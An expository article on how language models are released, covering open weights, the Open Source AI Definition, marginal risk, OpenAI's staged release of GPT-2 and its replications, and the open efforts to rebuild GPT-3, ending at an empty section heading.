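# Open-source community norms and the pacing of language model release

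## How language models are released and what open-source developers expect

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Chatbots, coding assistants and many translation tools use language models. Anyone who trains one has to decide whether to publish it, when, and on what terms. Some developers keep their models private or sell access to them, while others let anyone download a copy. Since OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, several developers have tried something in between.

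Volunteers, academics and rival companies also influence how language models are released. They rebuild models that a developer withholds, adapt the ones it publishes, and often object when it makes them wait. Many of them learned their habits in open-source software, where programmers publish code so that others can use and improve it, and those habits affect how fast models spread. Many people now build on downloadable models. In the 2026 developer survey in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79% of respondents used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both.

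### Weights, and why nobody can take them back

Developers mainly decide whether to publish or withhold a model's weights. A model consists of many layers of numbers. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) distinguishes the rules for passing information between layers, which the designers fix in advance, from the numbers themselves, called weights, which the model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable software and hardware can run the model and alter it.

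Much of the money spent on a language model goes to training. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would cost about $6 million at early-2024 cloud prices. Leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the result of that spending for the price of the download.

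Once someone has a copy of a model's weights, the developer has no way to get it back. A hosting site can remove the model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone else saved or re-hosted. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a fault for all its users at once, whereas a company that has published the weights can only offer a corrected version and hope that people switch to it. Open-weight models "come with no undo button" (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). A developer that delays a release can therefore still publish later, but it cannot reverse a release it has already made.

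### From private models to full open source

Developers can release a language model in several ways that fall between secrecy and full publication. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options on a six-level scale, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar one. The table draws on both.

| Form of release | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls | Example |
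|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Nothing directly | Everything | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Send requests through a website, app or programming interface; sometimes adapt the model on the developer's terms | Monitoring, safeguards, who may use the model and for how long | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Gated download | Run and alter the model after registering or getting approval | Who receives a first copy | The larger Grover model in 2019 (University of Washington) |
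| Open weights | Run and alter the model on their own machines | New versions, which users may ignore | DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
| Weights, data and code under a use-restricted licence | Study how the developer made the model as well, but not put it to the uses that the licence forbids | The right to object to a breach | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Full open source | Use, study, modify and share the model for any purpose | New versions, which users may ignore | Olmo (Ai2) |

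In a staged release, a developer moves through these forms over time. It may publish a small version of the model before larger ones, give a few groups of users access before everyone else, or offer hosted access before releasing the weights. The developer uses the time between stages for work such as watching for abuse and studying possible harms. Solaiman found no standard interval between stages, and thought that substantial research of this kind usually takes several weeks and sometimes years. Developers do not always control the timing. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

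Gating has a similar weakness. According to Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), the team behind Grover, a model that imitates fake news, gave the larger weights to researchers who asked by email, then published them for everyone several months later. But an approved researcher can forward a file to an unapproved one, and the developer may never find out. Solaiman calls gating an unreliable technical mechanism for downloadable models, but grants that it creates some obstacle. That seems right, since a gate slows the first wave of copying but the developer should not count on it for much more.

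### What "open source" requires

Companies and journalists often call any downloadable model open source. The Open Source Initiative (2024), a non-profit that has maintained the definition of open-source software since 1998, set a stricter standard on 28 October 2024 with version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study and modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make this possible, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

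An open-weight model may come with only its weights. Users can run it privately and train it further, but they have no good way to trace a strange answer to the training data that caused it. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) gives the example of Olmo, which the research institute Ai2 released with its training data and snapshots saved during training. Researchers could therefore add new information to the data and watch the model memorise or forget it.

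Few models meet the definition. When volunteers tested it, five models passed, including Olmo and EleutherAI's Pythia, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok failed. BLOOM would probably have passed with a different licence. Its developers banned certain harmful uses, which conflicts with the freedom to use a system for any purpose. In August 2026 Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the definition requires.

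Some critics think even this standard is too weak, because a developer can meet it without publishing all the training data. Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, argued that the training data is a neural network's source code because it programs the network. A year after the definition's release, FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) reported that two prominent critics, Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens, still rejected it. The Open Source Initiative replies that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to its data, and that requiring full publication would exclude open source from fields such as medicine, where the law forbids sharing patients' records. In November 2026, the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) opened a series of meetings on the definition's future.

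The dispute over data matters less to the pace of release than one might expect. Weights are enough to run a model, adapt it or remove its safeguards. The training code and data matter more to a group that wants to build a comparable model from scratch. More importantly, the definition specifies what a developer must publish but sets no deadline, so a developer could hold a model back for a year and still release it as open source. It also sets no safety conditions, because the Open Source Initiative treats responsible development as a separate conversation.

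### Where the expectation of speed comes from

So the pressure to publish quickly must come from custom. Part of it comes from academic research, where computer scientists post papers online as soon as they have written them and often attach the code. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), Linåker, Osborne and colleagues interviewed developers from 14 open model projects. They write that the habit spread to models, and that since 2021 it has become common to publish weights alongside the announcement or the paper.

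Developers mainly share models on Hugging Face, a company whose website stores models and datasets for others to download and discuss. Linåker and colleagues counted almost two million models there, and Stoltz and colleagues put the number added each day at one to two thousand. Only 1% of the models account for 99% of the downloads.

Many are derivative models, which people make by altering weights that someone else published. One common method is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, which can teach a model legal drafting or a neglected language but can also teach it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Another is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, with some loss of quality. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at four.

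Delays annoy people because they hold up this activity. Linåker and colleagues note that most open models are developed with little outside collaboration, so the community's share of the work starts on the day of release. Earlier research that they review found that Hugging Face users gather around a new model for a while, then leave for the next one. A developer that publishes late may find that users have already moved to another model.

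Researchers also want the weights so that other people can repeat their results. That is hard with a hosted model because the company can withdraw it, and Kapoor and colleagues complain that companies regularly do. Stoltz and colleagues advise social scientists to start with small, open models for much the same reason.

Open-source programmers also value having many people inspect code. One version of the argument, which Shevlane and Dafoe trace to the legal scholar Peter Swire, is that software flaws are hard to keep secret, so publishing the code helps those who fix it more than those who attack it. The benefit is less certain for models. Wider access makes it more likely that someone will notice a dangerous flaw, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that this is not guaranteed, and noticing a flaw does not fix the copies already in use.

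### The security profession's delay

In computer security, someone who finds a flaw in a program customarily tells the vendor privately, and the public hears of it after a delay that gives the vendor time to prepare a correction (a patch). People used to call this responsible disclosure. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that handles such reports, prefers "coordinated" disclosure. *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, published by CERT/CC, explains that vendors and finders disagreed about what was responsible. Vendors thought it irresponsible to publish a flaw without a patch, while finders thought it irresponsible to be slow about patching. According to CERT/CC, the process is meant to reduce the attacker's advantage while the flaw is being repaired. *An Overview of the Coordination Process* says the centre plans to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor,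 even if the vendor doesn't respond, unless it negotiates another date with the person who reported the flaw.

OpenAI described its staged release of GPT-2 as an experiment in responsible disclosure, a phrase borrowed from computer security. Its critics also drew on computer security to argue for publishing at once. Both sides had some reason to make the comparison. A delay can give defenders time to prepare for a flaw in a web browser or a model that writes convincing spam. But outsiders may also find the same flaw or build a similar model independently, which limits how long secrecy can help.

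The comparison between AI and software disclosure fails on remedies. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that disclosure works for software because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. They warn against assuming any of this for AI. As an example of disclosure without a patch, they cite a researcher who showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks.

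Published weights can be harder to deal with than a published software flaw. The description of a flaw loses most of its value to an attacker once everyone has patched, whereas a model keeps working and its developer cannot recall it. The comparison fits best where the harm depends on something people can patch. If a model is good at finding holes in software, delaying its release by a few months lets the owners of that software close some of them. No vendor can issue a similar fix for a model that is good at persuading people of falsehoods.

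Staged release also differs from security disclosure in who controls the timing. In security, the finder of a vulnerability and the vendor are usually different parties, and the finder's readiness to publish pushes the vendor to act. A developer that stages a release judges the danger itself, sets the delay and decides when the delay has served its purpose. The only outside pressure comes from people who want the weights or are building their own models.

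### Marginal risk

Arguments about whether a delay is worthwhile usually depend on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. For example, if an open-weight model can recite facts about a dangerous pathogen but the same facts are on Wikipedia, that ability adds little risk, even if the output looks alarming.

Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure. The analyst names the threat and who might carry it out, describes the risk and defences that exist without the model, looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the answer. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this procedure and found six incomplete, though they added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. The practice has been slow to catch on. *Frontier Open-Weight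 AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) still finds that most evaluations make no systematic comparison with existing tools and models.

Marginal risk also depends on when a model is released. In September 2026, Mozilla used figures from the research group Epoch AI to put the average gap between the best closed and best open models at about four months. The same model may therefore add considerable risk if released in January but little if released in June. Developers can take this as a reason to wait, or as proof that waiting is pointless because somebody else will publish soon. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of small, individually acceptable increases in risk can add up to a large one.

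Shevlane and Dafoe had objected to this reasoning in 2020. They argued that researchers should set aside the possibility that another group is about to publish the same thing, and ask which decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". Marginal risk is still the better measure of the effect of a single release, but Shevlane and Dafoe's question is better for judging a custom that hundreds of developers follow, because the baseline for marginal risk then consists largely of those developers' own earlier decisions.

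## GPT-2 in 2019: a model released in four stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a small research lab in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to publish it in full. The lab had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given a sentence or two, the model could continue in a similar style for a page or more, though a good result often took a few attempts. The best-known sample was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI published a much smaller version of the model immediately and the full version nearly nine months later. By then two students had put a model of similar quality online.

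### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes: 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and about 1.5 billion weights. It first reported the smaller three as 117, 345 and 762 million. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses that worried the lab, which were misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, spam and phishing. So in February OpenAI published only the 124M model, a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the larger models, the dataset and the training code. OpenAI wrote that it was not sure this was the right decision and promised to discuss it again in six months, but set no date for releasing anything more.

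*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, describes how OpenAI came to release GPT-2 in stages. Staff had been trying out early versions since 2018, and people urged them not to release the model before the American midterm elections that November. In January 2019, Google researchers wrote about a related model and mentioned long, realistic articles as an exciting application. OpenAI's staff doubted that Google would emphasize the risks and wanted to frame the subject first. A senior member of the lab said that withholding the model was partly a symbolic act.

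OpenAI's plan to release the model in stages dates from May, when it published the 355M model and first used the term "staged release". It judged that many other groups could already train a model as good as this one, and that it carried more risk than the 124M model but much less than the full model. OpenAI offered the two larger models to selected partners, and published a large collection of GPT-2's outputs and a simple detector so that others could work on recognising machine-written text.

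The 774M model followed on 20 August. By then OpenAI had research agreements with four institutions. Cornell University was studying how readily people believe machine-written news, and the Middlebury Institute was studying how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon was studying the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin was studying whether detectors still work after fine-tuning. OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of Cornell's readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, although a person had picked out some of the better samples. The result made OpenAI more cautious, but it released the model because its monitoring had found no attempts at malicious use and several good uses, such as completing code and correcting grammar, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version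 yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). OpenAI expected to publish the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or abuse of the 774M model changed its plans.

OpenAI published the full model on 5 November. Cornell had asked people to score the credibility of each model's text out of ten, and the averages were 6.07 for the 355M model, 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.91 for the full one. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to publish, and also wanted to help people building detectors. Other developers had released larger models since August, but OpenAI completed its plan to provide one full example of a staged release that others could learn from. The senior member Shevlane interviewed admitted that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to publish. GPT-2 remained OpenAI's last open-weight language model until 2025.

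### The argument for stages

OpenAI's policy team made its case across these announcements. It rests on five premises:

1. People can use a model that writes fluent text to produce propaganda, spam and impersonations more cheaply than before.
2. The danger grows with the size of the model, because a larger model produces coherent text more easily.
3. Nobody can foresee every misuse, but a developer can learn about a larger model by watching what people do with a smaller one.
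4. Other people can use the time between releases to prepare, for example by building detectors or studying the social effects.
5. Other groups that could build the same model will not publish it first.

If all five hold, a developer should publish the smallest model, watch what happens, and publish the next one if nothing alarming turns up. The case for this is stronger because nobody can take back published weights. Crootof (2019) grants this in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* but warns that following this reasoning strictly would hold up useful technology indefinitely, since nobody can rule out all future harm.

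OpenAI's own research gave the premises uneven support. The Cornell scores rose with model size, as the argument requires, but the difference between the two largest models was slight. Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists, which showed that extremists could misuse the model but not that any of them would. A developer that monitors a small model for real misuse learns only about the misuse it can detect.

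The staged release gave time to build detectors, but they were not very good. OpenAI's best one caught about 95% of the full model's text, while the lab thought a usable system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. To see why, suppose people write a million posts on a website and a spammer adds 10,000 with GPT-2. A detector that catches 95% of the machine-written posts and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones will flag 9,500 of the spammer's posts and 50,000 by innocent people. One that is right 99.9% of the time on both kinds will flag 9,990 and 1,000. OpenAI concluded that websites would also need human judgment and data about where a post came from.

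The last premise, that others would hold back, was the weakest, and OpenAI knew this. It wrote in February that some researchers could reproduce the model, and it hoped only that withholding the model would limit how many did so and allow time for discussion.

OpenAI's second argument did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. It expected later models to be much more powerful and wanted researchers to practise careful release before they needed it. Jack Clark, then the lab's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one. Evidence that GPT-2 was harmless could not refute this argument, but it made the delay harder to defend to people who wanted the model immediately and had been told that it was a threat.

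### Objections at the time

Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and critics suggested renaming the lab "ClosedAI". Others made more careful arguments. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, divided dangerous technologies into destructive and deceptive ones. Zhang argued that society can protect itself from destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons only by restricting access to materials and knowledge, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once people know about them. Stalin could fool people by erasing his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. After thirty years of Photoshop, almost everyone knows. Zhang expected readers to become sceptical of text in the same way, and wanted the model published so that they would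 hear about it sooner and researchers could check and extend the work. Zhang would still have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a date.

Public awareness is a better defence against a forged news story than against spam or fake reviews, which do their harm through volume. A reader who knows that machines write them still has to sort through them. Zhang also thought OpenAI's samples were too incoherent to be useful to a malicious user, but had linked to the wrong set of outputs. Zhang corrected the piece to say that the unselected samples were much closer in quality to the selected ones.

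The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected mainly to how OpenAI had handled the release. The lab had let a few journalists try the full model before academics could, and had published a list of risks without an assessment that anyone could test. EFF also rejected the comparison with security disclosure, since there was no vendor to issue a fix and OpenAI had given no date for publishing. It asked the lab to give academics the full model. Its larger worry was that if a respected lab stopped publishing its data and code, companies would find it easier to stop too. They already have commercial reasons to keep such work private, and publish mainly because other researchers expect it.

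OpenAI's partnerships only partly met this. Shevlane reports that the lab offered a group at the University of Washington a demonstration of the second- or third-largest model, but not the weights or control over how the model chose its words. The group decided it could not do its research that way and built its own model, Grover. Following EFF's advice would have increased the risk of a leak but given other researchers less reason to replicate GPT-2.

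*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) was more sympathetic. Jeremy Howard, of the research group fast.ai, estimated the cost of replicating GPT-2. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics chips a month to train, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many weights, so training it in a month would take about 80 chips. Renting them would cost about $50,000 at the prices of the time, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. Howard guessed that another organisation would need at least a couple of months, and he welcomed the breathing room.

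But the estimated cost of $100,000, which turned out to be very accurate, also troubled Howard. A foreign government planning a propaganda campaign could easily pay it, while most of the people who might build defences could not. Releasing the model would bring misuse sooner, and withholding it would leave fewer defences and less public understanding. Asked to choose, Howard wrote, "Frankly, I don't know."

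### Who waited and who published

OpenAI could not stop anyone else from publishing, so the delay lasted only as long as other groups chose to wait. Several groups trained comparable models during 2019.

| Developer | Date in 2019 | Model | What the developer published before OpenAI's full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | May | A chatbot model based on GPT-2 | No model larger than those OpenAI had released |
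| University of Washington and Ai2 | Late May | Grover, in sizes similar to GPT-2's | Smaller models and training code at once; the largest model in September |
| Connor Leahy | June | A 1.5B replica | No weights |
| Facebook and Harvard University | June | A 1.4B model, for research on detection | No weights |
| AI21 Labs | August | HAIM, a text generator | A 345M version |
| NVIDIA | August | Megatron, with 8.3 billion weights | Training code but no weights |
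| Students at Brown University | 22 August | OpenGPT-2, a 1.5B replica | The weights |
| Salesforce | September | CTRL, with 1.6 billion weights | The weights |

Few of those who waited seem to have been convinced that GPT-2 was dangerous. AI21, an Israeli company, thought the risk of fake news was overstated and doubted that anyone could suppress the technology, but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. A Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that it would have been unfair to publish first after borrowing so much from OpenAI. According to an OpenAI interviewee, NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity. Companies also have lawyers, press officers and internal reviews of papers, so their managers can stop a release, which a university department rarely can.

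The Grover team disagreed with OpenAI's policy but still kept its largest model from the public, mainly because its lead author, Rowan Zellers, wanted to avoid upsetting colleagues. Zellers thought the biggest danger was not releasing such models, because researchers would then have no defence when an adversary built one. The team had adapted its fake-news generator to detect fake news as well, which Zellers considered a good enough defence for the time being. The team published its training code, which mattered more in the end than the restriction on the weights, because the Brown students used it to build their replica.

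Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany who later co-founded the open research group EleutherAI, announced in June that he had replicated the full model and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and used free computing power from Google, worth about $43,000 by his estimate. Leahy distrusted what looked to him like a large organisation hoarding information. He also told Shevlane that OpenAI had made the model more enticing by declaring it off limits.

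Clark explained to Leahy in more detail how propagandists might use GPT-2, and Leahy accepted the point but still meant to publish. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of hypothetical superintelligent systems, told him that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm. The researcher said the important question was whether AI developers learned to be patient with one another before they had something dangerous to release. Leahy changed his mind at once because he did not want to become famous for breaking such a custom just as it began.

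Leahy's model was much weaker than GPT-2. In *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model*, he still decided not to release it, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model and partly because releasing it would undermine his message. Because the model was weak, his decision had little effect on the supply of good text generators. But it is the clearest evidence that OpenAI's second argument could persuade someone whom the warnings about misuse had not.

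Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, published their replica of GPT-2 on 22 August, two days after OpenAI wrote that no model of that size had been publicly released. *OpenGPT-2* argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, and that two master's students with no experience in language modelling had just copied it. It also argued that publishing would help defenders, since many others could copy the model too and large language models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. Shevlane found that Gokaslan and Cohen had also wanted to study GPT-2 itself but had not been given access.

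The students imitated OpenAI's unpublished dataset by collecting web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and rated highly. They estimated that training cost about $50,000, the same as Howard's estimate for a month of rented chips, but they had used about $500,000 worth of free computing on ten versions, and the first was the best. Gokaslan later thought that a patient person could have done it for under $10,000.

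The free computing came from Google, which also supplied Leahy, the Grover team and Salesforce. Gokaslan told Shevlane that for a while it was much easier to train a model like GPT-2 on Google's chips than on NVIDIA's, so each published replica advertised Google's hardware. Google's team asked the Brown students to release theirs quietly. The replicators would have struggled to pay for the work without a company that gained from their success, so the replications were not only a contest between a cautious lab and an open-source community.

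### How much time the delay bought

Holding a model back gains as much time as the developer plans to wait or as a free substitute takes to appear, whichever is shorter. This simple rule does not come from any of the sources cited here.

> time bought = min(planned hold, time until a free substitute)

OpenAI never set the length of the delay in advance, so the actual length has to be used in place of a planned one. The delay lasted 264 days, from 14 February to 5 November. The Brown students released their replica after 189 days, so the delay kept such a model from the public for a little over six months and had no such effect in the remaining 75 days.

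How long the staged release delayed malicious users depends on what counts as a substitute for GPT-2. The replica was generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2 at predicting text, but better than the 774M model that OpenAI had just released. Anyone who found the replica inadequate for that reason could use Salesforce's CTRL, which was slightly larger than GPT-2 and came out in September, about seven months after GPT-2 was announced. Someone who wanted only to write fake news could have done well with Grover, whose largest version was available from late May to anyone who could plausibly claim by email to be a researcher. Shevlane estimates that OpenAI delayed malicious users by about four to seven months, which roughly matches the times at which Grover and CTRL became available.

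The rule measures the delay for people who can only download a model. Anyone with money and some skill could replicate GPT-2 sooner, and by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. The delay therefore did more to stop casual misuse than to stop the well-funded propagandists whom Howard feared most.

Other groups' customs affect how soon a substitute appears. If Facebook and Harvard had published their 1.4B model in June, and if it wrote about as well as GPT-2, the delay would have gained about four months instead of six. Other developers' restraint may therefore have added two months. On the other hand, the delay created some of the pressure that ended it, because OpenAI's refusal to share the model drove the Grover team and the Brown students to build their own, and its publicity helped draw in Leahy.

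### Misuse and the verdict on the experiment

With the final release in November, OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It added that it could not know of every threat and that determined people could build such models themselves. For a full-size model, this evidence covered only the 75 days since the Brown release. The lack of strong evidence could mean that OpenAI had overestimated the danger, or that nobody was in a position to notice a few thousand machine-written posts.

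In 2024 Clark, by then at the AI company Anthropic, looked back on the decision. He compared the problem to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). He thought it was a serious mistake to use imagined future risks to justify policy in the present. By then a programmer could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*).

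Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success because it delayed the model's spread and several groups cooperated, though others knowingly undermined it. He is less hopeful about staged release as a method. Progress in AI comes in small steps that everyone publishes, so most of the knowledge needed to copy a new model is already public. Nearly 500 organisations had papers accepted at a single large AI conference in 2020, and researchers build their careers by publishing. Shevlane concludes that new rules on risk have a very insecure footing in a field organised like this. He also faults OpenAI's design of the release for giving outside researchers too small a part in studying the model.

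Some of the restraint continued after GPT-2's staged release. In early 2020, Google withheld the weights of a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot, citing safety and bias, and Microsoft did not share a 17-billion-parameter language model. A senior member of OpenAI attributed Microsoft's decision to worries about the risks of generated text. Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers on these projects, so it is hard to tell how much such worries mattered compared with the usual commercial reasons for keeping an expensive model private.

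## Open research groups rebuild GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020, was much harder to copy than GPT-2. It had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI published none of them. Volunteers, a rival company and a publicly funded project spent the next two years building open substitutes. By the summer of 2022, open developers had also begun to restrict their own models.

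### GPT-3 stays on OpenAI's servers

In June 2020 OpenAI started offering hosted access to GPT-3 through an API. It later quoted its original reasons in a comment to a US government agency. Sales would help pay for research, safety and policy work. OpenAI also found it hard to predict how people would use the model, and thought hosted access was safer because it could respond to misuse and widen access gradually. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, OpenAI promised to cut off anyone who used GPT-3 for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign).

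This was still a kind of staged release, but the stages no longer led towards publishing the weights. By September OpenAI (2020) had received tens of thousands of applications for the API, and it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. Microsoft (2020) called the licence exclusive, though OpenAI still served other customers through the API.

### Who built the substitutes

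Connor Leahy, who had withheld his GPT-2 replica in 2019, founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao in July 2020. According to EleutherAI, its first members gathered on the chat service Discord to build an open copy of GPT-3. Many of them had no background in machine learning. Working in their own time and without funding, they first put together the Pile, a large public collection of training text. They then built their own models, and later Meta and BigScience, a research collaboration, each built a much larger one.

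| Model | Released | Weights | Who supplied the computing | Who could download it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (EleutherAI) | March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion | Google, through a research programme | Anyone |
| GPT-J (EleutherAI) | June 2021 | 6 billion | Google, through the same programme | Anyone |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI) | February 2022 | 20 billion | CoreWeave, a cloud company | Anyone |
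| OPT-175B (Meta) | May 2022 | 175 billion | Meta | Approved researchers |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | July 2022 | 176 billion | The French state, on a public supercomputer | Anyone, under a use-restricted licence |

Volunteers could collect text and write software in the evenings, but somebody else had to supply the chips, as with the GPT-2 replicas.

Meta could fund its own work. It let people download the smaller OPT models freely but gave the weights of the largest only to researchers in universities, government and industry whose applications it approved. Its researchers complained that restricted access to large models had made it hard to study how the models work and to reduce their bias and toxicity.

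BigScience also complained that a few companies controlled such models. Hugging Face coordinated the project, which had over 1,000 contributors from 66 countries and 250 organisations, according to Linåker and colleagues. The French government subsidised the project's computing time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. Its model, BLOOM, was the first in the table that the general public could download at GPT-3's full size.

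### EleutherAI's case for publishing

EleutherAI's plans repeatedly raised safety concerns, which the group answered in a blog post, *Why release a large language model*. The post argues that some important safety research, especially research into how models work internally, requires the weights of large models, and that some abilities appear only at large sizes. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so the group was confident that models of this scale were not "world-endingly dangerous". It wanted researchers to do this safety work before someone built a model that was that dangerous.

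EleutherAI did not think that developers should publish everything. It would not release a model with a quadrillion weights, over five thousand times as many as GPT-3, because nobody could know what such a system might do. Size has turned out to be a poor guide to danger, since later models with far fewer weights than GPT-3 outperform it.

EleutherAI also argued in the post that OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage when it published the GPT-3 paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model is to build. EleutherAI said that anyone with enough money could now build one, and that if volunteers with donated computing could do it, "just about anyone can". It expected a small number of the most dangerous people and organisations to cause nearly all the harm, and saw no way to keep the technology from them.

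EleutherAI's remaining argument was that delaying release does not make the public less vulnerable to deception. Like Hugh Zhang in the GPT-2 debate, it compared language models to Photoshop. It complained that companies could put a model behind a commercial API at little cost and take credit for safety, while troll farms and social media algorithms went on misleading people. Withholding a model is therefore not enough, but it may still be useful, particularly against people who want large amounts of cheap text.

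Leahy no longer argued for patience. In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, he said that convincing digital content would keep getting cheaper whether or not EleutherAI released anything, so the group could do the most good by giving academics access. Stella Biderman, who later led EleutherAI, similarly told the US Senate that its founders felt OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-3 had stifled research on what such models can do and how they go wrong. In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe had warned against reasoning like Leahy's.

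### How long GPT-3 stayed scarce

EleutherAI's post cited OpenAI's estimate that it was at best about six months ahead of replications. The actual lead depended heavily on who was trying to replicate GPT-3. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Cottier, 2022) identified nine models similar to GPT-3 and recorded each one's development dates, cost and team size, and what its developers published. Companies disclose little of this, so many of the figures are estimates, each with a range that Cottier thought 90% likely to contain the true value. He counted a model as a replication if it had the same design as GPT-3 and came within 2% of its scores on standard tests.

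DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had a better model called Gopher within seven months of the GPT-3 paper but did not release it. Meta was the first group to set out to replicate GPT-3, succeed and publish. Its model, OPT-175B, came 23 months after the GPT-3 paper and barely qualified as a replication, since it scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests. In January 2023 Cottier added a correction saying that both OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall.

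A free substitute for GPT-2 had taken only about six months. Cottier attributes the longer wait for a GPT-3 substitute to the computing needed to train GPT-3, about a hundred times as much as GPT-2, and to OpenAI's decision not to publish even a small version. EleutherAI was therefore right that rich companies would soon catch up, but wrong that just about anyone could. Its own volunteers never matched GPT-3, since they trained GPT-NeoX-20B with only about a sixth of the computation and it performed significantly worse.

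Waiting made GPT-3 cheaper to rebuild. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $12 million on its final training run and Meta spent $1.7 million. The difference was mainly due to Meta's newer generation of NVIDIA chips. Including trial runs and experiments, the estimated totals were roughly $49 million and $6 million.

The GPT-3 paper also helped. It listed the settings OpenAI had used in training, such as how much to adjust the model at each step. Developers usually find good settings by running many smaller experiments. Cottier estimates that the list saved anyone copying GPT-3 about 8% of the computing bill, or $440,000. EleutherAI used some of the settings because it could not afford a full search. OpenAI withheld its training code, and Cottier's best guess is that publishing it would have saved EleutherAI two months and Meta two weeks. If so, withholding the code delayed a group of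 volunteers about four times as long as a company with its own engineers, which suggests that it might do little to slow well-funded propagandists.

Cottier also asked why developers kept models private, which Shevlane had been unable to ask Google's researchers. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that ethical concerns were the main reason the company had not released its chatbot model LaMDA. Turc admitted that this can sound like public relations but thought the managers were genuinely worried. This is one person's account, and Google also had commercial reasons for keeping the model private.

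### The five-year forecast

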